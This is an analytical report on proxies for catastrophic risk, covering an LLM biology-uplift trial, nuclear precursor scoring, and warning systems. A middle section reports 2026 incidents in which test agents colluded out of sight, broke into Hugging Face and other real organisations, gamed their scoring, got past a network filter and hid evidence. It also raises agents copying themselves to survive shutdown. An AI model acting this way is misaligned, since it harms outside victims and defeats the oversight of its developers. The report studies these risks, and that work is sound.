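Before 2025, laboratory studies of AI uplift had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants, run by the nonprofit Active Site. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

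The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Three core tasks, all using low-risk materials, represented the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find methods and choose materials themselves. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

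Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

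Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it. That difference was significant (P = 0.025), but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

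Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for each possible size of effect. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

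### What nine completions can rule out

The AI group's success rate of 5.2% was 0.79 times the internet-only group's 6.6%, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the Bayesian one by coincidence. If 6.6% is the true rate with only the internet, AI could have cut it to about 1.6% or raised it to about 17%. Four more successes in the AI group would have doubled the ratio to 1.58.

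Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and the results are strong evidence against an effect that large. Experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated both groups, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The averages also hide large differences between people. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at joining DNA and 12% at producing the virus. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, only about 2% would have managed both, yet 6.6% completed all three core tasks. A few capable people accounted for many of the successes. An accurate estimate for the average novice could therefore be a poor guide to what the most able novices can do, and they are more likely to be dangerous.

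The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the steps into a single project. The five successes without AI therefore do not mean that 6.6% of beginners could build a virus at home.

### Why the scores and the trial disagree

Written tests may overstate how much AI models help in the laboratory because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know which details to give a model or how to recognise a wrong answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavier AI use did not predict success at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see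 it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses transcripts and laboratory notebooks to challenge the explanation that beginners failed because they lacked manual skill. To join the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

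Bad advice can explain why AI failed to help with this step, but manual skill may also matter, since 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed. Those 29 were probably more able than the rest, so their 41% success rate is probably too high for beginners in general.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. This is an optimistic estimate of the benefit of better advice on this one step, but it shows how quickly the trial's result could become outdated.

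*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial gives some reason to doubt this, because at least four in five people in both groups failed to join the DNA or to produce the virus, even though the organisers had provided everything they needed. But an attacker could practise for longer than the trial's eight weeks. Both articles come from SecureBio, which developed the VCT and has an interest in whether such tests matter.

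The trial may also have studied the wrong people. A trained biologist can ask precise questions and reject bad advice, and may need help with only one difficult step. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but they had excluded anyone with more than a little experience. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. These trials would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

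### Biological design models

Chatbots learn mainly from text, whereas biological design models learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences and can propose new molecules or whole genomes. Researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs worked and killed *E. coli*.

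Training compute is a poor warning sign for these models, because even a relatively small model can become capable if it is trained on detailed biological data. By the usual formula, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion DNA bases, each counted as a token, would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. It is also below the 10^23 threshold that President Biden's revoked order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

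The number of AI-enabled biological tools is not a much better indicator of risk. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 released since 2019. Developers intend them for purposes such as designing medicines, and a hundred more might add less danger than one model that can redesign a human virus.

A model's training data is more informative. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed limits on access to a narrow range of new and sensitive pathogen data. Some developers already leave out virus data, but others can add it later if it is public. The number of downloadable models trained on data from human viruses, and how many of them had a safety assessment before release, would be a better indicator than the total. Counting them would first require an agreed list of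 dangerous datasets, which does not exist.

Design models have usually required expert users. Lee and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI agents could operate them for beginners. Many of the seven models tested chose the right tool about 80% of the time when the question described a function, but did worse when it described a realistic project. In two case studies, agents could run the tools, but not reliably. Several models also refused many of the riskier requests, so a low score could reflect refusal as well as lack of ability. The agents' success rate is worth tracking, but it does not show whether a design would work in a laboratory.

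### What a trial would need

The number of participants needed depends on how often people succeed without AI. Let p₁ be the success rate with only the internet and p₂ the rate with AI. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference with the one-sided 5% test that Hong and colleagues planned, each group needs roughly

n = 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Internet only | With AI | People per group |
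|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% (the effect the trial was designed to detect) | 70 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% (three times as many successes) | 110 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (twice as many) | 350 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times as many) | 1,800 |
| 50% | 70% (1.4 times as many) | 100 |

Detecting a 1.4-fold benefit would take about 3,600 people at the completion rate of the 2025 trial, but only 200 if half the participants could succeed without AI. A longer trial or participants with more training could raise the success rate, and people with more training are also closer to the group that worries many researchers. Participants would need more than the four hours of AI instruction given in 2025, because a determined attacker would have time to learn to use a model effectively.

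A single trial cannot validate a test score because it pairs only one score with one practical result. Researchers could give an older model to one group and a newer model to another, then see whether the higher-scoring model helps people more. They would have to keep each group's models fixed, unlike in 2025, when participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through a trial. Before the next trial, researchers could publish a prediction based on the new models' scores. If several predictions proved accurate, developers could use the tests with more confidence between trials.

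Even if test scores reliably predicted laboratory success, they would not be enough to calculate the hazard rate. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* could only estimate that a fivefold uplift would be associated with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Righetti proposes a trial about every six months. Four leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running, so even at that pace some models would be released untested. He considers the delay tolerable only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards later, which it cannot do once anyone can download the model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year of the same size would cost about $4 million. The British government has put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, so money need not be the main obstacle. Righetti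 says too few people can run such studies. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year.

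## What can incidents and near misses say about a much larger event?

Near misses show which safeguards are failing. In the nuclear industry, they have also produced usable estimates of how often a severe accident would happen, but those estimates depend on mandatory reporting, a count of operating time and a detailed model of how accidents unfold. Nobody has all three for AI. Deliberate attacks with pathogens have killed so few people that their history is a poor guide to the worst possible attack.

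### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

A severe nuclear accident usually involves core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Core damage is too rare for regulators to learn much from counting cases. Since 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US nuclear regulator has also studied precursors, which are events that would have led to core damage if something else had gone wrong.

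According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), plant operators report failures, a first screening removes about 85% of the reports, and analysts examine the rest. In a full analysis, they mark the equipment that failed as failed in a computer model of the plant, leave everything else with its usual chance of failing, and calculate the probability of core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

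Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. If the other generator has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and the staff then have a 1 in 50 chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000. The highest such probability on the regulator's list of significant precursors is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama that an engineer started while using a candle to check for air leaks.

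The scores can then be added up. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, give the reasoning. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the scores of all the precursors in a period, then

expected number of core-damage accidents ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Dividing the sum by the number of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) gives a yearly frequency. For example, one precursor at 1 in 1,000 and ten at 1 in 100,000 add up to 0.0011. If they occurred over 100 reactor-years, the estimated frequency is about 1 in 90,000 per reactor-year.

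Precursors are much more common than accidents, so they can reveal changes in risk that accidents are too rare to show. The world's commercial reactors had five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years: three at Fukushima, one at Chernobyl and one at Three Mile Island. This rate of 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year has a 95% interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and it averages old reactors with much safer new ones. Using precursors, Wheatley and colleagues estimated that core-damage frequency at US plants fell by about two orders of magnitude after Three Mile Island.

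The accuracy of the sum depends heavily on its largest terms. According to Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), US plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If analysts had scored those two half as high, the total would have been about a third lower.

The models also have gaps. Wheatley and colleagues report that 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010 involved something missing from the regulator's models. The industry already had decades of experience, and one Swiss plant had more than 10,000 pages of documentation for a single model.

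### The AI agent incidents of 2026

The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

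*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. In 122 runs of AI agents, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs.

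A nuclear analyst would estimate how likely each break-in was to become a catastrophe, but there is no accepted model for doing that here. Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in becomes a catastrophe only if the agents escape notice for long enough (1 chance in 20), reach a system that could cause mass harm (1 in 50) and go on to cause it (1 in 1,000). Multiplying these gives a score of 1 in a million, which would barely count as a precursor at a nuclear plant. If each of the three guesses is ten times too low, the score is 1 in 1,000 and the event is a significant precursor. Five such incidents would add either 0.000005 or 0.005 to the expected number of catastrophes, and the published evidence doesn't settle which figure is closer.

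For AI, the method is more useful for finding weak points. In the July break-in, the separation between agents and the barrier between the test and the internet both failed, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack had ended. Anthropic's tests also had a faulty barrier to the outside world. If two companies made the same mistake independently, some of their competitors are probably making it too.

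### Did capability scores give any warning?

The dates allow a rough check on whether rising capability scores came early enough to be useful.

| 2026 | Capability measurement | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| February | METR estimates a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| April | | Earliest of the Anthropic breaches, disclosed on 30 July |
| May | METR lists an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more | |
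| June | METR cannot give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheats | |
| July | | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| September | | OpenAI stops a training run after an agent gets past a network filter, according to Press Trust of India |

Capability scores rose before the incidents. The 12-hour estimate came about two months before the first known breach and five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Scores on cyber tests were also rising over that period. But METR's time horizons have been rising since 2019, so any incident in 2026 would have followed a record score. Nobody had named a score at which developers should expect agents to leave their test environments, so developers could not have known to check their barriers in February.

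METR's finding in June that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in its test environment was a more specific warning because it concerned a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Within six weeks of the finding, agents trying to understand a scoring system broke into Hugging Face. Six weeks is enough time to inspect a test network, but the finding came after the earliest Anthropic breach, so it could not have warned of that one.

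The April breach might have been the best warning of the July break-in if outsiders had known about it. If Anthropic had found and disclosed it by the middle of May, OpenAI would have had almost two months to look for the same fault. An incident is therefore a leading indicator for other companies only if the first company finds and reports it quickly.

### Where the incidents fall on a warning scale

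Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, developed a 0-to-5 warning scale that can grade these incidents without a probability estimate. They track seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI system: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. They published the scale in February 2026, before the incidents came to light, and did not say what the current level is.

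| Level | Main criteria | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Signs appear only in research or controlled tests | The UK institute's 10 runs with unsanctioned actions |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign | The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, if they are unrelated |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across real incidents, or two signs in one system | Unauthorised access at both companies, and coordination between agents in the July break-in |
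| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three signs in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm | Breaches of real organisations, and a model's attempt to hide evidence of misbehaviour |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections do not work, and harm is large-scale | None known |

The break-in at Hugging Face fits Level 3 best because it combined at least two of the seven signs. The agents gained access beyond authorised limits, which the framework classes as acquisition of resources, and coordinated with each other in a way that evaded human control, which it classes as manipulation. They arguably showed a third sign by pursuing the scoring system instead of the task.

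A strict reader could justify either level 4 or level 1. The framework joins many of its criteria with "and/or", so a single case of measurable harm may be enough for level 4, even if incidents are not widespread. But level 1 covers behaviour in controlled evaluations, and the agents were being tested, not used by customers. The framework has no rule for rating a controlled test that harms a real victim.

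This ambiguity matters because a warning scale is meant to settle in advance how people will respond. Recording the AI system's setting separately from the location of the harm would remove most of the ambiguity. The July break-in would then count as a test under setting and a real attack under location of harm.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

The number of incidents can rise even as an activity becomes safer. If AI agents cause twice as many incidents in a year while doing five times as much work, the rate per hour of work falls by 60%. Nuclear regulators can divide the number of incidents by reactor-years. The obvious equivalent for AI is hours of agent work, broken down by how much access the agents have, but companies do not routinely publish this figure.

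The UK institute's figures are unusual because they include the total number of runs. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. Counting the 19 individual actions instead gives 16 per 100 runs, which makes the problem look twice as common. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because testers choose tasks that are likely to expose bad behaviour.

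Changes in counting rules can also look like changes in safety. Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004) reports that in 1987 the US precursor programme began including only events with a score above 1 in a million in the main part of its report. Analysts had found 63 precursors that year, and 33 met the new test. Comparing those 33 with the previous year's 34 would suggest that safety had held steady, while comparing all 63 would suggest that it had sharply worsened. Because the criteria and models changed so often, Sattison advises against drawing overall trends from the programme's reports.

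Even a consistent count of precursors doesn't measure their severity. The programme identified 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and 58 in 1980 and 1981, so the yearly average rose from about 15 to 29. Sattison calls the two rates similar, perhaps because more reactors were operating by then. But the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell fourteenfold, from 2.3 to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, because the later events were less dangerous. More recently, Hunter reports that the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period, but the total risk from them shows no significant trend.

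US nuclear plants have little chance to hide an event, because the law requires them to report it, resident inspectors watch their daily work, and the penalties are severe. Public knowledge of AI incidents depends much more on what companies choose to disclose and what victims notice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, so the number of reports may rise as companies learn to comply, whether or not their models become more dangerous. A database compiled from press coverage would also be biased, because it would grow whenever journalists took more interest in AI.

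Historians face the same difficulty. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay that compiles wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters, finds apparent increases in the 1500s and the 1900s, even for famines, which improved farming should have made rarer. It attributes much of the rise to better records.

### The record of biological attacks

The longest relevant record for pathogens contains few deaths. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture cites a search by Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone that found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. They killed 9 people and injured 806. Twenty-one of the attacks took place in the United States, and anthrax was the most common agent.

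Two episodes account for most of the deaths and injuries. In 1984, followers of the Rajneeshee religious movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill, 93% of all the injuries. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused 5 of the 9 deaths. All the other attacks over the 50 years killed 4 people and injured fewer than 55.

Leigh concludes that attackers have lacked the capability to cause mass casualties, because groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly and failed. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, and AI or better tools reduce the skill required, the number of past deaths will understate the future danger. The number of attempts is a better guide to how many people want to cause such harm, though public records will miss plots that nobody discovered.

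The record also leaves out two other routes to a pandemic that Leigh describes, a laboratory accident and a government weapons programme, neither of which depends on terrorists becoming more capable.

### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Researchers often extend a record of small events to larger ones with a power law. Let N(x) be the yearly number of events that kill more than x people. Then

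N(x) = N(x₀) × (x₀ / x)^α

where x₀ is a size at which events are common enough to count, and the exponent α sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Suppose one event a year kills more than 10 people. An event that kills more than 10 million is a million times larger, so the formula divides the yearly rate by a million to the power of α.

| Exponent α | Yearly rate of events that kill more than 10 million |
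|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.75 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 | 1 in a million |

The answer changes a thousandfold between the first row and the last, and a short record doesn't contain enough data to determine which row applies. With n events above the starting size, the standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of n. For 30 events in 30 years and an estimated α of 0.75, the 95% interval would run from about 0.48 to 1.02, which covers every row of the table. Narrowing the interval to within 0.05 either way would take more than 860 events, or more than eight centuries at one a year. Even then, the answer could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

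The exponent also determines which sizes of event cause most of the deaths. At α = 1, events that kill 100 to 1,000 people cause as many deaths in the long run as those that kill 1,000 to 10,000. At α = 0.5, each tenfold size range causes about three times as many deaths as the range below it, so most of the expected harm comes from events too rare to have appeared in the record.

The biological record does not support even this calculation. The 33 attacks killed fewer than 10 people in total, so none reached the starting size in the example.

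Larger historical disasters offer a test of the method. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade, or about 0.02 a year. Above that size, an exponent of about 1 fits well and implies 0.002 events a year that kill at least 10%. Below that size, it fits poorly. It predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1%, but only about 0.08 a year occurred.

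A historian who knew only the rate for 0.1% events and assumed an exponent of 1 would therefore have predicted 0.008 events a year at the 1% level. The actual rate was 2.5 times that. Many of the smaller disasters may have gone unrecorded, or they may have been less common than the formula implies. The 2.5-fold error arose over a single tenfold increase in size. Going from 10 deaths to 10 million takes six such increases, and the same error at each would compound to a factor of about 240.

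### Do small and large events share causes?

All of these extrapolations assume that large events are bigger versions of small ones, which is often true for nuclear reactors. In September 1977, a pressure-relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later scored at 1 in 1,000. Less than two years after the Davis-Besse event, a stuck relief valve contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Wheatley and colleagues say that similar, smaller events preceded every major nuclear accident.

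Wheatley and colleagues also describe how the 2011 tsunami flooded two neighbouring plants, causing an accident at Fukushima Daiichi and a near miss at Fukushima Daini on the same day. Three of Daiichi's reactors suffered core damage. Daini kept one of its four external power lines, its staff managed the emergency well, and its reactors avoided core damage. Even so, Wheatley and colleagues caution that precursors may not fully capture rare disasters that exceed what a plant's designers planned for.

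Small biological attacks have less in common with a pandemic. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so an attack with it harms few people beyond those directly exposed. With a contagious disease, the outcome depends on R, the average number of people each patient infects. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches 1 / (1 − R) people on average, including the first, which is 2 people when R is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity or public-health measures stop it. Data from a hundred anthrax attacks would therefore help very little in estimating the damage from one attack with a pathogen whose R is 3.

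The largest disasters in history have had different causes from most industrial accidents. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. Technological disasters killed far fewer people. Many of the worst events combined several causes, as when famine weakened Europe's population before the Black Death. The essay argues that technology alone is unlikely to raise the danger far above its historical rate, because past inventions have not caused disasters on this scale. That argument is weaker for a technology that can copy itself or coordinate on a large scale, and the essay notes that AI resembles the historical causes of catastrophe in both respects.

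The AI incidents of 2026 probably share some causes with a larger loss of control. Both require agents to act outside their limits and people to fail to stop them. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the attack to them, but a catastrophe might involve AI systems that keep operating after people try to shut them down, for example by copying themselves to machines their developer does not control. As with contagion, there may be a threshold above which incidents keep growing even after someone notices them.

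If so, how long agents go undetected and what access they keep after discovery would be more informative than the number of incidents. At Hugging Face, three days passed between the end of the attack and its disclosure, and OpenAI took another four days to identify its own agents. Developers could report the same intervals for every incident, and whether their first attempt to stop the agents worked.

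## How can a proxy be validated when the catastrophe has not happened?

No one can check these proxies against worldwide catastrophes caused by AI or engineered pathogens, because none has occurred. Researchers can check them against smaller or earlier events, compare them with other measures, and test predictions recorded in advance. Economists have tested warning systems for financial crises in these ways, with more than a hundred cases to learn from, and the systems still predicted new crises only modestly better than guesswork. Proxies for catastrophic risk have been tested far less.

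### What quiet years can rule out

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p in every year. The chance of n years without one is then (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, a quiet record rules out a rate if that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives, for all but very short records,

highest rate the record allows ≈ 3 / n

Eighty years without a catastrophe rule out rates above about 3.7% a year. A rate of 3% remains possible, because it would still give a 9% chance of 80 years without one. Lowering the limit to 0.2% a year would take 1,500 years without a catastrophe.

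The record for advanced AI is much shorter. If we start counting when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, four quiet years rule out only rates above about 53% a year. (The shortcut of 3/n is inaccurate for so few years, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

Quiet years also do little to distinguish between the rates that people argue about. After 80 quiet years, the evidence favours an annual rate of 0.02% over 0.2% by a factor of only 1.16. It would take more than 1,600 quiet years for that factor to reach 20. All these figures assume a constant hazard rate. If new technology has raised it, the quiet years before the change provide little evidence about the risk after it.

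The record is even weaker for extinction, because only survivors can consult it. If every inhabited planet had the same unknown yearly extinction rate, everyone who looked back would find a history without extinction, whether the rate was 0.01% or 1%. Some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence about the rate. Others reply that a low rate would leave far more people alive to look back, so being alive is still evidence for a low rate.

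This problem matters much less for smaller catastrophes, since a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive to record it. Other species also provide evidence about natural extinction risk, but there is no such comparison group for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for natural extinction, based on how long the human genus has survived. That limit is consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, whose extinction would not have prevented people from recording it.

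### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers often cannot wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Relying on a surrogate can lead to serious mistakes. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths.

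The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats would reduce deaths in about 1,500 patients whose extra beats had responded to the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The death rate more than doubled even though the drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate for the risk of death.

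In 1989, the year the trial stopped using the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a valid surrogate. Statisticians usually turn it into four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.

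In symbols, with S for the surrogate, T for the outcome and Z for the treatment, the fourth criterion is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The heart drugs failed the fourth criterion because they could suppress extra beats but also provoke fatal heart rhythms, and a count of extra beats did not reflect the second effect.

Several proxies for catastrophic risk fail validation because the effect of a change on risk depends on why the proxy changed. The cost of DNA screening is one example. Training compute, when used as a proxy for AI capability, has the same weakness, as GPT-5 showed.

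The heart drugs also show why researchers cannot simply multiply correlations along the causal chain. Correlations of 0.7 between compute and capability, and between capability and serious incidents, imply a correlation of 0.49 between compute and incidents only if compute affects incidents solely through capability. That assumption might fail if, for instance, the developers with the most compute also have the best security. Without the assumption, the correlation between compute and incidents could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1.

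Researchers cannot test Prentice's fourth criterion against a catastrophe that has not happened, because the test needs data on the outcome. They can test it against an earlier step in the causal chain. For example, they could compare models with similar scores on a biology test and check whether some help beginners more than others in a laboratory. If some do, the score misses something that affects how much a model helps them.

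### Early warning of financial crises

In a currency crisis, a country's money suddenly loses value, or its central bank uses up its foreign reserves to prevent that. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a warning system that monitors a range of economic indicators. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the system issues a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

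Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, explain how the system sets its thresholds. It compares each country with its own history. If the threshold for growth in lending is the 80th percentile, the indicator signals whenever lending growth is among the highest 20% of that country's monthly figures. Every month then falls into one of four groups:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
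|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (hit) | B (false alarm) |
| No signal | C (miss) | D (correctly quiet) |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator signals in calm periods with how often it signals before crises:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of 1, and lower is better. For each indicator, the system uses the threshold that gives the lowest ratio. A later version combines the signals into a single index, weighting each indicator by 1 divided by its ratio, so one with a ratio of 0.25 counts four times as much as one with a ratio of 1.

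*Early Warning System* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000) applied the method to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. The best monthly indicator of currency crises was an unusually high or low real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for price differences between countries). Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.22, and a crisis followed 62% of its signals, compared with 27% of all months.

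An indicator with a high hit rate can still predict poorly if it gives many false alarms. The gap between domestic and foreign interest rates gave a signal before every banking crisis for which there were data. But it also signalled so often in calm periods that a crisis was less than 4 percentage points more likely after a signal.

### How the warnings did on new crises

These results describe crises that the researchers already knew about. Berg and Pattillo asked how well the system would have predicted the Asian crises of 1997. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995, the last month for which someone in April 1997 would have known whether a crisis followed within 24 months. They then applied the system to later data from 23 countries and counted an alarm whenever the estimated chance of a crisis was above 25%.

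| | Crisis followed | No crisis followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The system missed three-quarters of the 122 months that came before a crisis. A crisis followed 37% of its alarms, compared with 24% of months without an alarm. The difference is statistically significant, but the test probably overstates the evidence because many of the 122 months can precede the same crisis. With a stricter cutoff of 50%, the system gave six alarms, five of them correct, and missed 117 of the 122 months.

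The noise-to-signal ratio on the new data is about 0.6. Throughout 1996, the estimated risk of a crisis stayed below 17% in Thailand and Indonesia, which were about to have one, and above 30% in Brazil and the Philippines, which at that point were not.

Two rival models did worse. One had explained 69% of the variation in how badly the Mexican crisis of 1994 affected 20 countries. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to 1997, even its best version explained only 5% of the variation in how countries ranked. Another economist later got good "predictions" of 1997 by making small changes to that model, but only after seeing the outcome. Berg and Pattillo conclude that the only tough test of a model is an event that happens after the model is designed.

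Other assessments are slightly more favorable. In the Federal Reserve paper *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison finds that an extended version of the system anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses. Kaminsky (2000) studied 102 crises in 20 countries and rejects the view that the Asian crises were a new kind that nobody could have forecast. On that account, economies were fragile before the Asian crises, as they had been before earlier ones, so a measure of fragility should still be useful.

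The fairest test of a model is to run it in real time, as IMF staff have done since 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one model with a long forecasting horizon beat both guesswork and the judgements of rating agencies and private analysts. Two short-horizon models from the private sector generally performed poorly.

Studies disagree about whether the global financial crisis of 2008 could have been predicted. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, examined more than sixty possible causes and could not link most of the commonly cited ones to which countries suffered. They point out that predicting the timing, which a warning system must also do, is harder still. Beutel (2018), a paper from Germany's central bank, finds that conventional statistical models would have predicted the crisis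 for many countries from earlier data, mainly on credit booms, asset price booms and external imbalances. But economists choosing a model's variables in 2018 already knew that a credit boom had preceded the crash, so this is a weaker test than a forecast published in 2006.

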